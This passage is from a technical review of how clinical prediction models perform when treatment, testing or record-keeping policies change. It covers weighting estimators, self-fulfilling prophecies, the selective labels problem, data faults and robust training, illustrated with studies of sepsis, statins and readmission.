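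Kim's estimator adds a correction based on a fitted model of the outcome. To see how much the correction helps, Kim simulated a policy that cut the odds of treatment to a tenth, which is close to the change in the two-site example. Kim added errors to the policy and outcome models. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the final model's coefficients with 5,000 cases.

| Typical error added to the policy model, in log-odds | With the correction | Plain weighting |
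|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Plain weighting did better only when the fitted policy was almost perfect, which an analyst can't expect with real doctors. The simulation had no hidden confounders, and the correction doesn't adjust for them.

Kim also applied the method to over 110,000 medical appointments in Brazil, where the treatment was a text-message reminder and the outcome was a missed appointment. Clinics can suddenly change how many reminders they send, for example when a budget runs out. For the women whose predicted risks Kim plotted, sending more reminders lowered the predicted risk of a missed appointment in every age group, most at ages 40 to 50. Kim did not compare these predictions with what happened at a clinic that had changed its reminders, so their accuracy depends on the records containing whatever determined who got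 a reminder.

### Forecasting performance without treatment

Error measured on an ordinary test set can favour the wrong model when the goal is to predict untreated risk. Boyer and colleagues simulated data in which about half the patients received a treatment that lowered the outcome. They fitted one model without weights and another with weights that made the untreated patients represent everyone. On the ordinary test set, the unweighted model had the lower average squared error, 2.9 compared with 5.5. When nobody received treatment, the unweighted model's error was 3.6 and the weighted model's was 1.0, and weighting the test set also gave these figures.

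They then studied statins in 4,149 Americans who had no cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins. They trained two models on half of these people and tested the models on the other half. The table gives the results for current care and for a policy of no statins, using the doubly robust estimate described earlier.

| | Usual model | Model built for untreated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, current care | 0.069 | 0.072 |
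| Squared error, no statins | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| AUROC, current care | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| AUROC, no statins | 0.740 | 0.751 |

Each model is slightly better at the task for which it was built, though the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The change between the two policies is larger. Without statins, the squared error is about 30% higher for the usual model, which generally underestimates untreated risk. But its AUROC is also higher, so the model ranks people better while its errors grow. (The text of the paper describes the AUROC as lower without statins, but the reported estimates are higher.)

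The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Modelling the loss puts the usual model's squared error without statins at 0.086, while plain weighting puts it at 0.109. The two should agree on average if both underlying models are right, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one of those models is wrong. Running more than one estimator is an easy way to check for such errors, although a hidden confounder could bias all the estimates in the same direction.

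### Using both arms of a trial

Many hospitals assign treatment by a strict rule, so weighting fails because no comparable patients went untreated. For example, a hospital might phone every discharged patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* handles this case with a randomized trial. Testing a model on the control group directly measures how well it predicts untreated outcomes, but using only that group wastes the data from treated patients.

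Averaging the AUROCs from treated patients and controls can pick the wrong model. Suppose a trial randomly treats half of each group in the two-site example, and treatment doesn't help group L. Site A's model, which ranks L above H, has an AUROC of 0.567 among treated patients and 0.445 among controls. The average is 0.506, higher than the 0.494 for a model that ranks H above L. But H has the higher untreated risk, so the second model is the right one. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* proves that averaging can pick the wrong model only if that model is more closely correlated with the effect of treatment than the right one is.

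The paper's method makes one estimate by reweighting the treated group to represent untreated patients, using each person's untreated risk as estimated from the control group. It makes a second estimate by removing the estimated effect of treatment from the treated group's actual outcomes. It then averages the two estimates and combines the result with the control group's AUROC.

The researchers tested this on a trial of follow-up calls with 1,518 patients discharged from a Michigan hospital. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index. Using only the control group, the researchers would have needed a trial of over 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They needed only 200 with their method and nearly 500 with simple averaging. In a separate experiment with data on antibiotic resistance,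 simple averaging ranked models less accurately than using the control group alone.

This kind of trial assigns treatment at random, so it doesn't require data on hidden confounders. The method still relies on good estimates of untreated risk and treatment effects, and 200 patients is a small sample for estimating either.

### Repeated forecasts and several treatments

Patients often return for another forecast after starting treatment. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these repeat forecasts using the records of 4 million people in the UK, half for building models and half for testing them. Their example is Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. At her second visit, three months later, she has taken medication and her blood pressure has dropped to 120. The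 table shows three models' estimates of her 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

| Model | First visit, with medication | First visit, without | Second visit, with medication | Second visit, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.68% | 15.32% | – | – |
| Effect of medication taken from trials | 12.79% | 17.25% | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| The same, using blood pressure before treatment | 13.01% | 17.54% | 13.01% | 17.54% |

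Like PREDICT, the ordinary model wrongly makes medication appear to raise Jane's risk. The next model avoids this by fixing the effect of medication at the value found in trials. But at the second visit it counts the benefit twice, once because she takes the medication and again because her blood pressure is lower. Using her blood pressure from before treatment avoids this double counting.

A similar confusion almost led France to exclude smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people during the pandemic. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of deaths from COVID-19, based on over 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, so it counted part of the harm from smoking under those diseases. The developers warned against reading the result as an effect of smoking.

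To allow for diet, exercise and several drugs at once, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues represented each treatment by its effects on blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. This raised the average gap between forecast and observed risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. They brought it back to 0.1 by using an ordinary predictive model for the first visit and trial results for every later change.

These figures offer limited reassurance because the test mostly assumes that the treatment effects built into the models are correct. Nobody can observe how long treated people would have gone without a heart attack if they had not taken medication, so the researchers calculated those times using the same effects. Assuming somewhat larger or smaller true effects changed the overall results very little.

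They also tried the weighting method of Keogh and van Geloven, which doesn't rely on trial results. It suggested that their final model was poorly calibrated, but the result was unreliable. Even with millions of patients, poor support made the weights extreme and reduced the effective sample size to a small fraction of the data. When they used the same approach to estimate treatment effects, the direction of the effects reversed, a sign of confounding by reasons for prescribing that were missing from the records.

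One result agrees with the statin study. A version of the AUROC for survival times, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.880 for forecasts without blood pressure medication and 0.869 for the ordinary model under current care. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues explain that doctors give the medication mainly to people at higher risk, which brings their risk closer to everyone else's. Without the medication, the risks are further apart and patients are easier to rank, so the higher number doesn't mean the model is better.

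### When the model's advice changes the treatment

A model that guides treatment also changes the treatment policy, and this can make its forecasts come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

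To see what happens to the AUROC, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour and the hospital used to treat them all.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone had radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After, when only patients with slow-growing tumours had it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model appears to have improved. This is because it predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and the policy it led to increased the difference in outcomes between them and other patients.

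Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both. In their setting, if a hospital used to give everyone a treatment that helps everyone, then withdrawing it from patients predicted to do badly always harms them and never lowers the AUROC. This is true however accurate the model was on past data, so a successful test at another hospital doesn't rule out harm. In their simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

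Doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small-cell lung cancer meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence what they predict, cites medical research showing the same effect in resuscitation decisions. If doctors don't resuscitate patients they expect to die, those patients die, and the records appear to confirm the forecast.

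A model's AUROC can also fall when doctors use its forecasts to help patients. Suppose a third site has never treated group H or group L, and its model correctly forecasts risks of 40% and 30%. Doctors respond by treating everyone in group H, whose risk falls to 20%. The model's AUROC drops from 0.555 to 0.433 because group H now has fewer heart attacks than group L. Someone who looked only at the AUROC might withdraw the model, even though treatment based on its forecasts halved the number of heart attacks in group H.

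A change in AUROC can therefore mean either benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which it is in a simple case where the model uses one yes/no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Former policy | Who gets treatment now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
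| Treat no one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because treatment changes for only one of the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with slow-growing tumours still receive the same treatment, so if the gap between the groups grows, the other group must be doing worse. Most models use many features, and most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so the table would rarely apply exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to look for harm when a hospital has already deployed a model without a proper evaluation, and advise against relying on it for new models.

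### Why calibration doesn't settle it

Checking calibration would have revealed the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a hospital that treated the gap as ordinary drift would refit the model, which would then forecast 30% and be perfectly calibrated. The harmful policy would remain, and the new forecasts would seem to justify it.

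Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then using it has not changed patients' average outcomes. Either each group of patients still gets the same treatment as before, or treatment has changed only for groups that it neither helps nor harms. Any treatment change that affected a group's outcomes would have changed its risk and made the old forecasts wrong.

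This result concerns forecasts of outcomes under whatever care patients receive. A forecast of untreated risk can remain correct after the model changes who gets treatment. But the outcomes of treated patients no longer test it directly, so the hospital would need weighting or a trial to check whether it is still accurate.

### Measuring success by outcomes

A model that guides treatment should therefore be judged by whether patients do better under the policy it creates, not by its accuracy. The analyst can forecast this with the weights from earlier in this section by averaging patients' outcomes instead of the model's losses. At site A, treating only patients with forecasts above 27% would leave group H untreated. Each of the 200 untreated patients in the records would count as five, so their 80 heart attacks would become 400, compared with 240 under the present policy. That would be enough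 reason to reject the rule, provided the records contain the doctors' reasons for treating.

The radiotherapy hospital couldn't have made this calculation because it had treated everyone, so its records contained no untreated patients with fast-growing tumours. Any hospital that considers withdrawing a universal treatment has the same problem, and can learn the effect of withdrawal only from outside evidence, such as a trial.

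The simplest check after deployment is to compare patients' outcomes with those from before the model was introduced, separately for important groups. But any difference may be due to other policy changes or to a trend that had already begun. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. In such a trial, researchers give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors or hospitals did not get it. They point out that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI after approval concentrates on predictive performance, and monitoring this would not have detected the harm in the radiotherapy example.

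A hospital that strictly follows its model's advice also loses the evidence it needs to test the next version, because it treats every patient with a high forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes one solution, a hold-out group of patients who do not receive the treatment the model recommends. This provides data on untreated patients with high forecasts, but it withholds care that might help, so it is easiest to defend when there isn't enough treatment for everyone or when nobody yet knows whether it works.

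## Checking the forecasts at real sites

If a second site already follows the new policy, an analyst can forecast the model's performance from the first site's records, then run the model on the second site's patients and compare its performance with the forecast. Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their worst-case method this way in 2021, using a model that diagnoses sepsis.

### A sepsis model at a second hospital

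The data came from 278,947 emergency department visits to Hospital A over four years. Patients had sepsis in 2.1% of the visits. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest to train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on vital signs, two laboratory tests, age and sex.

Hospital B supplied another 96,574 visits. Its patients were very similar in age to Hospital A's, and 39% were female, compared with 42% at Hospital A. But doctors at Hospital B ordered a lactate test, which is common when they suspect sepsis, for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The other test, a white blood cell count, was missing for 27% of patients at Hospital A and 28% at Hospital B, so the comparison is only about how often doctors order lactate tests.

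Subbaswamy and colleagues computed worst-case accuracy at Hospital A for a range of shares, holding disease status and demographics fixed. As the share shrank, the percentage of tested patients in the worst-case subsample rose, reaching 23% at a share of 0.39. They expected accuracy at Hospital B to be at least as high as the worst-case estimate at that share. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the worst-case estimate, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

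The subsamples also explained the fall, because the correlation between having sepsis and being tested was weaker in the smaller ones. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the testing rate would reduce its accuracy only slightly.

### Why the match is weaker evidence than it looks

A worst case is a lower bound on accuracy, so accuracy at Hospital B could have been anywhere above it without contradicting the method. The close match could mean that the difference in policy between the hospitals happened to lower accuracy about as much as a difference of that size can, or that something else lowered it. One pair of hospitals isn't enough to tell which.

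The share of 0.39 is open to question too. If Hospital B tested every kind of patient 2.1 times as often, a share of 0.11 / 0.23 = 0.48 would be enough to cover its policy. Worst-case accuracy at 0.48 is the same or higher, so Hospital B's accuracy might have fallen below the bound for 0.48. But if Hospital B tested some kinds of patient three times as often, neither share would cover its policy. The overall testing rates don't show which case holds, so the analyst would have to compare the rates for each kind of patient.

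The forecast also assumes that sepsis is equally common at both hospitals, but 2.1% of patients had it at Hospital A and 2.8% at Hospital B. A model that never predicts sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at Hospital B. Its accuracy would fall by 0.7 percentage points even though testing policy can't affect its predictions. Part of the real model's fall in accuracy could also come from the difference in sepsis rates.

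Accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare disease. Only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients had sepsis, so a model that missed all of them could still be about 98% accurate. At that accuracy, with an effective-sample share of 0.39, the confidence interval would be roughly ±0.4 points, which is wide compared with the differences being measured. The percentage of sepsis patients the model detects would be more informative, but with only 210 such patients and the same effective-sample share, its margin of error could be as much as ±11 points.

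### Replacing the bound with a prediction

Once the second site's records are available, its policy is no longer unknown. The analyst can forecast performance under that particular policy, which gives a number that can turn out too high or too low. This makes for a stricter check:

1. Fit the second site's policy, using only the decision and the variables in Z.
2. Reweight the first site's records to that policy and average the losses.
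3. Reweight them again, this time to match the second site's distribution of Z as well.
4. Run the model at the second site and compare its actual loss with the forecast.

It is best to write down the forecast before step 4. Suppose the model from the laboratory example moves to a hospital where 40% of patients are sick instead of 50%. Doctors there test 50% of the sick and 12% of the healthy, and the model's observed accuracy is 66%.

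| | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 75% | – |
| New testing policy, same patients | 69% | −6 |
| New testing policy and new patients | 74% | +5 |
| Observed at the new hospital | 66% | −8 |

The effects of the testing policy and the population nearly cancel out, leaving 8 points of the 9-point fall unexplained. The cause could be a hidden confounder, a data fault or a decision that has different consequences at the new hospital. An analyst who compared only the first and last rows might blame the testing policy for the whole fall.

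How much of the change is attributed to policy and how much to population depends on which is changed first. Changing the patients first gives +1 point for the population and −2 for the policy, because less testing does less harm where fewer people are sick. The unexplained 8 points are the same in either order.

### Readmission at four Boston hospitals

In real data, most of the performance gap between sites can remain unexplained. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,237 admissions at four hospitals in one health system. Its models used age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model identifies most readmissions and most of the patients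 it flags do return. The average score was 0.661 at the hospital that supplied a model's training data and 0.616 at the other three.

To see whether differences between patients explained the gap, the researchers gave more weight to training patients who resembled those at the other hospital. Almost none of the scores improved substantially. This correction is designed for covariate shift, but the relationship between the features and readmission apparently also differed across hospitals. Each extra day in hospital was associated with 1.9% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital, but 1.3% higher odds at Brigham and Women's and 1.0% higher at Faulkner.

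Length of stay depends partly on when staff decide to discharge a patient, so different discharge policies could produce this pattern. The study didn't test that explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest several others, including unrecorded differences in severity and different diagnosis coding habits. The readmission rates also ranged from 21.1% to 43.3%, and a patient who returned to a hospital outside the health system would not appear in the records as readmitted.

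No logistic regression model except Massachusetts General's had an AUROC above 0.6, even at its own hospital. Models this weak have little performance to lose, so the modest gap between 0.661 and 0.616 doesn't show how well a strong model would transfer.

A random forest trained at McLean, a psychiatric hospital, ranked patients at Massachusetts General almost as well as that hospital's own model. The researchers concluded that readmissions at Massachusetts General are easier to predict. When a model scores lower at one site than at another, the cause can therefore be either that the model transfers badly or that outcomes at that site are harder to predict.

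### Weekdays and weekends

Jeanselme and colleagues avoided this confusion by comparing two models on the same patients. They used data from 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital and predicted survival from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. They trained one model on patients admitted on weekdays and the other on the same number of patients admitted on weekends, then tested both on weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference between the two models' C-indexes. The C-index is a version of the AUROC for survival times.

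Some developers leave out information about when and how often staff order tests, hoping the model will transfer better. The study compared several ways of using or ignoring this information.

| What the model uses | Transfer loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Results, timing and missing-test flags, while also learning to predict the next tests | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Results, timing and missing-test flags | 0.011 | 0.009 |
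| Results in order, without timing or flags | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Last results only | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Last results and the number of tests | 0.017 | 0.010 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that their own approach, the first, transfers best, but the differences are too small for a firm ranking. The transfer loss is an absolute difference, so chance alone makes it positive even for a model that transfers perfectly. If the true difference were zero, the average loss would be about 1.3 times its standard deviation, and the first three rows are close to that ratio.

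The results give developers no reason to expect that ignoring observation patterns will protect a model from this kind of shift. Models that ignored the patterns were generally less accurate when the researchers split the patients at random, regardless of the day of admission. Pike's results across 204 hospitals were less favourable to observation patterns, perhaps because hospitals differ from one another more than one hospital's weekends differ from its weekdays.

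### Sites that test less record fewer diagnoses

All these checks assume that the second site's records show the true outcomes. But if a diagnosis requires a test, a site that tests fewer people will also find fewer cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It may have affected the sepsis comparison, because Hospital B ordered more lactate tests. If some of the results led to diagnoses that doctors would otherwise have missed, part of Hospital B's higher sepsis rate came from its testing policy.

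Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. At each, a model flags 60 of the sick patients and 40 healthy ones. The first hospital tests everyone. The second tests only the 50 most obvious cases, 45 of whom the model flagged, and records everyone else as healthy.

| According to the records | Hospital that tests everyone | Hospital that tests 50 patients |
|---|---|---|
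| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 |
| Share of them flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94% |

The patients are alike and the forecasts equally good at both hospitals, so every difference in the table comes from the testing policy. At the second hospital, 35 of the 40 sick patients the model missed are not recorded as sick, and 15 sick patients it correctly flagged count as false alarms. Leaving untested patients out of the evaluation wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still appear to detect 90% of cases.

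Ulichney and Coston published an estimator for this problem in June 2026. It uses one hospital where only tested patients have a known outcome, and a new hospital where the analyst knows the patients' features but none of their outcomes. The expected loss at the new hospital is then

Expected loss = average over the first hospital's patients of (frequency ratio × T / π × loss)

The frequency ratio is how many times as common patients with these features are at the new hospital as at the first. T is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that doctors at the first hospital test such a patient. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and doctors at the first hospital test a quarter of them, each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8. The estimator combines these weights with a model of the loss, as the doubly robust estimates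 described earlier do.

This requires four assumptions. The recorded features must account for any link between testing and the outcome, and they must have the same relation to the outcome at both hospitals. Doctors must test at least some patients of every kind. Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also appear at the first one.

The researchers tried the estimator on the eICU records by training a model at one hospital and forecasting its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The first experiment used real patients but simulated their outcomes and testing decisions, so the true error was known. In the simulation, older patients had a higher risk and became less likely to be tested as the selection grew stronger.

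The new estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the mix of patients made the forecast error too high, and more so as testing became more selective. Correcting only for testing worked at the original hospital but gave biased forecasts elsewhere. The new estimator's advantage was less clear when the researchers counted noise as well as bias. Correcting only for the patient mix did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for testing did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

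A second experiment used real test results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. The methods sometimes disagreed substantially, but nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so the experiment can't show which forecast was closest. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because the features were mostly demographics and admission details, whereas doctors order a troponin test because of signs such as chest pain. In the paper's simulations, every estimator became more biased as an unrecorded variable more strongly influenced both testing and the outcome.

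Another limitation is that the estimator corrects only for outcomes that a testing policy leaves unrecorded. If the model uses test orders as inputs, a different policy at the new hospital will usually also change the relation between features and outcome, which breaks the second assumption.

A more direct remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have left untested. At the second hospital in the example, testing a random tenth of the other 950 patients would find about five of the 50 missed cases, and each would count as ten in the evaluation. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this method requires no assumption about why doctors order tests.

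### Policy change, population change or data fault

Broken software can also make a model fail. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time falls, users may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the database join that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

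They simulated the first case by adding copies of inactive users, and the second by setting activity to zero for a random half of users. They then estimated the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
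| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gives more weight to past users with little activity, who often left. This is right if users have lost interest, but after a failed join, many users recorded as having no activity are actually active and will probably stay. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones at the lowest total distance and carries over the old outcomes. It assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not, which holds for a failed join but not for a change in behaviour. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

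A change in record-keeping policy can cause the same trouble if it changes what a blank means, as with the vaccination records described earlier. The analyst therefore needs to know the cause before choosing a method. These signs can help:

| | Policy change | Population change | Data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other facts that staff don't decide | Same | Usually different | Same, unless the fault affects those fields |
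| How often similar patients get a test | Different | Same | May differ in the dataset but not in the original order log |
| Results of similar patients who had the test | Usually the same | Same | Sometimes different, with sudden zeros, blanks or new units |
| When the change starts | With a new rule, shortage or team | Often gradually or by season | Often with a software update |
| Whom to ask | The staff who make the decision | The people who handle referrals and admissions | The people who maintain the database |

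No single row is conclusive. If doctors rely on unrecorded symptoms, a stricter testing policy will change the results among tested patients. At Stanford, the share of blood cultures that were positive rose when doctors ordered fewer cultures, though nothing was wrong with the data.

Leest and colleagues propose a method that combines the editing and reweighting described earlier, for cases where several changes happen together. The analyst uses technical records, such as whether each join succeeded or which software version produced a value, to measure a fault in the data. The analyst then reproduces the fault in old data with known outcomes and reweights those data using only variables that the fault did not affect.

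On the streaming data with missing values, the average error in the F1 score was 0.068 with this method, 0.099 with ordinary reweighting and 0.112 when assuming no change. On loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error, 0.029 compared with 0.034 for this method. The faults were all artificial, and in these experiments the researchers specified which ones were present. In a separate experiment with four simultaneous faults, the average error fell as they specified more of them.

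The researchers also followed the streaming model through twelve weeks of data with five added faults. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have made little difference, while a less obvious error in payment types did much more harm. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply as the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled. This drop also occurred without the added faults. The method missed it, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

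### Finding who is affected

A small average fall can hide a large one in some group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a procedure called SHIFT that looks for such groups, using records with known outcomes from both sites. It begins by dividing the change in average loss into two parts. Let μ₀(x) be the average loss on patients with features x at the old site and μ₁(x) the average loss on such patients at the new one. Then

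Change in loss = (average of μ₀ over new patients − average of μ₀ over old patients) + average of (μ₁ − μ₀) over new patients

Covariate shift causes the first part and concept shift causes the second, and a change in testing policy can contribute to both. The first stage of SHIFT tests whether either part has harmed any group above a chosen size by more than a chosen amount. It uses half of the data to find a candidate group and the other half to test it. The second stage tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the harm.

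The researchers applied it to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. The datasets contained 7,468 and 6,515 records. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both parts of the change.

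When the same variable explains both parts, its definition may have changed. The researchers checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals had counted emergency visits differently. Once they corrected this, the first part no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any group, so the apparent difference between the hospitals' patients was largely a data error.

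A negative result from SHIFT does not rule out a harmful change. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each site, the first stage detected a harmful change in the relation between features and outcome only 56% of the time. The second stage lists a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset can produce a long list. Checking how each site extracted those variables is an easy way to start shortening it.

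## Deciding what to do with a fragile model

A model fails a policy-shift test when its estimated performance under a policy that some site might adopt is worse than its users can accept. The developer or hospital can then switch to another model, limit where staff use this one, adapt it to each site, or collect more data. The right choice depends mostly on what they know about the new site. They only need to describe the dangerous policy to write a warning, but they need data from the site itself to adapt the model.

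### Is there a better model?

A bad result is a reason to drop a model only if the alternative is better. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. qSOFA is a natural fallback because it uses no laboratory tests, so a change in test ordering shouldn't harm it. But the sepsis model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every share, even on the subsamples where the sepsis model did worst. This is only mildly reassuring, because when a disease is this rare, a less accurate score can still find more of the patients who have it.

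They also trained a second model to withstand changes in test ordering, and compared the two models, each on its own worst-case subsample. The robust model's advantage grew as the share of patients in the subsample shrank, but it was significant only at shares of 0.1 or less. A share of 0.1 allows a decision to become ten times as likely, which is enough to cover testing every patient in a group that now gets a lactate test 11% of the time. It also leaves few cases to learn from, since a tenth of the 10,000 evaluation patients includes only about 21 with sepsis. A hospital that expects its testing rate only to double would have little reason to switch to the robust model.

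### Training a model to ignore the ordering policy

The robust model was a random forest with the same features and settings as the ordinary one, except that Subbaswamy and colleagues weighted the training patients. They first fitted a model of how likely doctors were to order each test, given a patient's sepsis status, age and sex. Each patient's weight was 1 divided by the probability of the decision doctors actually made. The table applies this weighting to the invented hospital from the first section.

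| Patients | Number | Probability of this decision | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Sick, untested | 20 | 0.20 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 900 |
| Healthy, untested | 810 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 900 |

After weighting, 10% of tested patients and 10% of untested patients are sick, as if staff had chosen whom to test at random. The crude model, which uses only whether doctors ordered the test, would now predict a 10% risk for everyone. A real model would still learn from test results and vital signs. The weights depend on disease status, but they are used only during training, when the outcomes are already known.

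Weighting makes the crude model worse at the original hospital and better after most changes in testing:

| Policy | Average loss, ordinary model | Average loss, weighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors test patients they suspect | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| Staff pick 170 patients by lot | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| Staff test everyone | 0.227 | 0.090 |
| Doctors test patients they suspect, after family doctors refer twice as many diseased people | 0.094 | 0.155 |

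For small changes, the ordinary model is still better. If doctors keep testing 80% of sick patients, the weighted model has the lower loss only once they test more than 24% of healthy ones, up from 10%. The last row shows that the weights protect only against changes in testing. When more sick people arrive, the test order is useful evidence, but the weighted model does not use it.

This method is a version of the surgery estimator, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria developed for models that must work at unfamiliar sites (*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, 2018). The modeller draws a causal graph and marks the decisions that may differ between sites. In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, the records don't include smoking, and hospitals have different prescribing policies. Aspirin use is therefore a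 sign of smoking, but a stronger one at some hospitals than at others.

Leaving aspirin out of the model doesn't solve this. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so the amount of pain patients report also depends on the prescribing policy. If the modeller can only choose which features to keep, the only safe choice is to keep none. The surgery estimator uses both features but removes the prescribing policy from the calculation:

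Forecast probability of cancer ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The model no longer treats aspirin as evidence of smoking, but it still accounts for aspirin's effect on pain. The paper proves that surgery works whenever choosing features works, and also in some cases where choosing features fails.

The surgery estimator shares the weighted model's weakness at sites similar to the training sites. In simulations, ordinary regression had lower errors at those sites, although its errors grew quickly as the policy became less like the training policies. Results were mixed on real data, where nobody knows the true causal graph. The researchers predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, training on some seasons and testing on another. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests, but in one of the others it had the highest, 54.8 compared with 47.7 for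 ordinary regression.

The robust sepsis model also relied on an assumed causal graph in which test orders depend only on sepsis status, age and sex. If doctors also order a lactate test because a patient's heart is racing, the weights don't fully remove the effect of that habit from the model. The worst-case test holds the same three variables fixed, so it can't reveal this mistake.

### How robust models have done since

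Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ordinary models frequently beat models restricted to stable relationships on realistic benchmarks. Developers usually can't tell from the training sites which relationships are stable. Even if they can, those relationships may not predict much.

Zhang and Li (2026) report a more favourable result in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on three hospital systems while penalising it for retaining information that identified the hospital. At a fourth hospital, its AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training, and its performance at the training hospitals was no worse. This is weak evidence because they report results for only one held-out hospital, which they don't name, and give no confidence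 intervals. Their method also assumes that hospital practice changes the records but not the outcome, which is wrong whenever treatment works.

In the study of nine intensive-care databases described earlier, robust training reduced errors by a few percent at most. Londschien and colleagues argue that such gains matter more than they seem to. For several databases, a model trained only on local patients needed data from about twice as many patients to match the robust model as to match the ordinary one.

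### Restricting where staff use the model

A warning takes the least work, because it needs no retraining or new data. The sepsis model did worse as test orders became less closely tied to the disease, so a warning may be appropriate for hospitals that test widely. This decline doesn't justify a ban, since Subbaswamy and colleagues considered the model safe under a wide range of ordering patterns.

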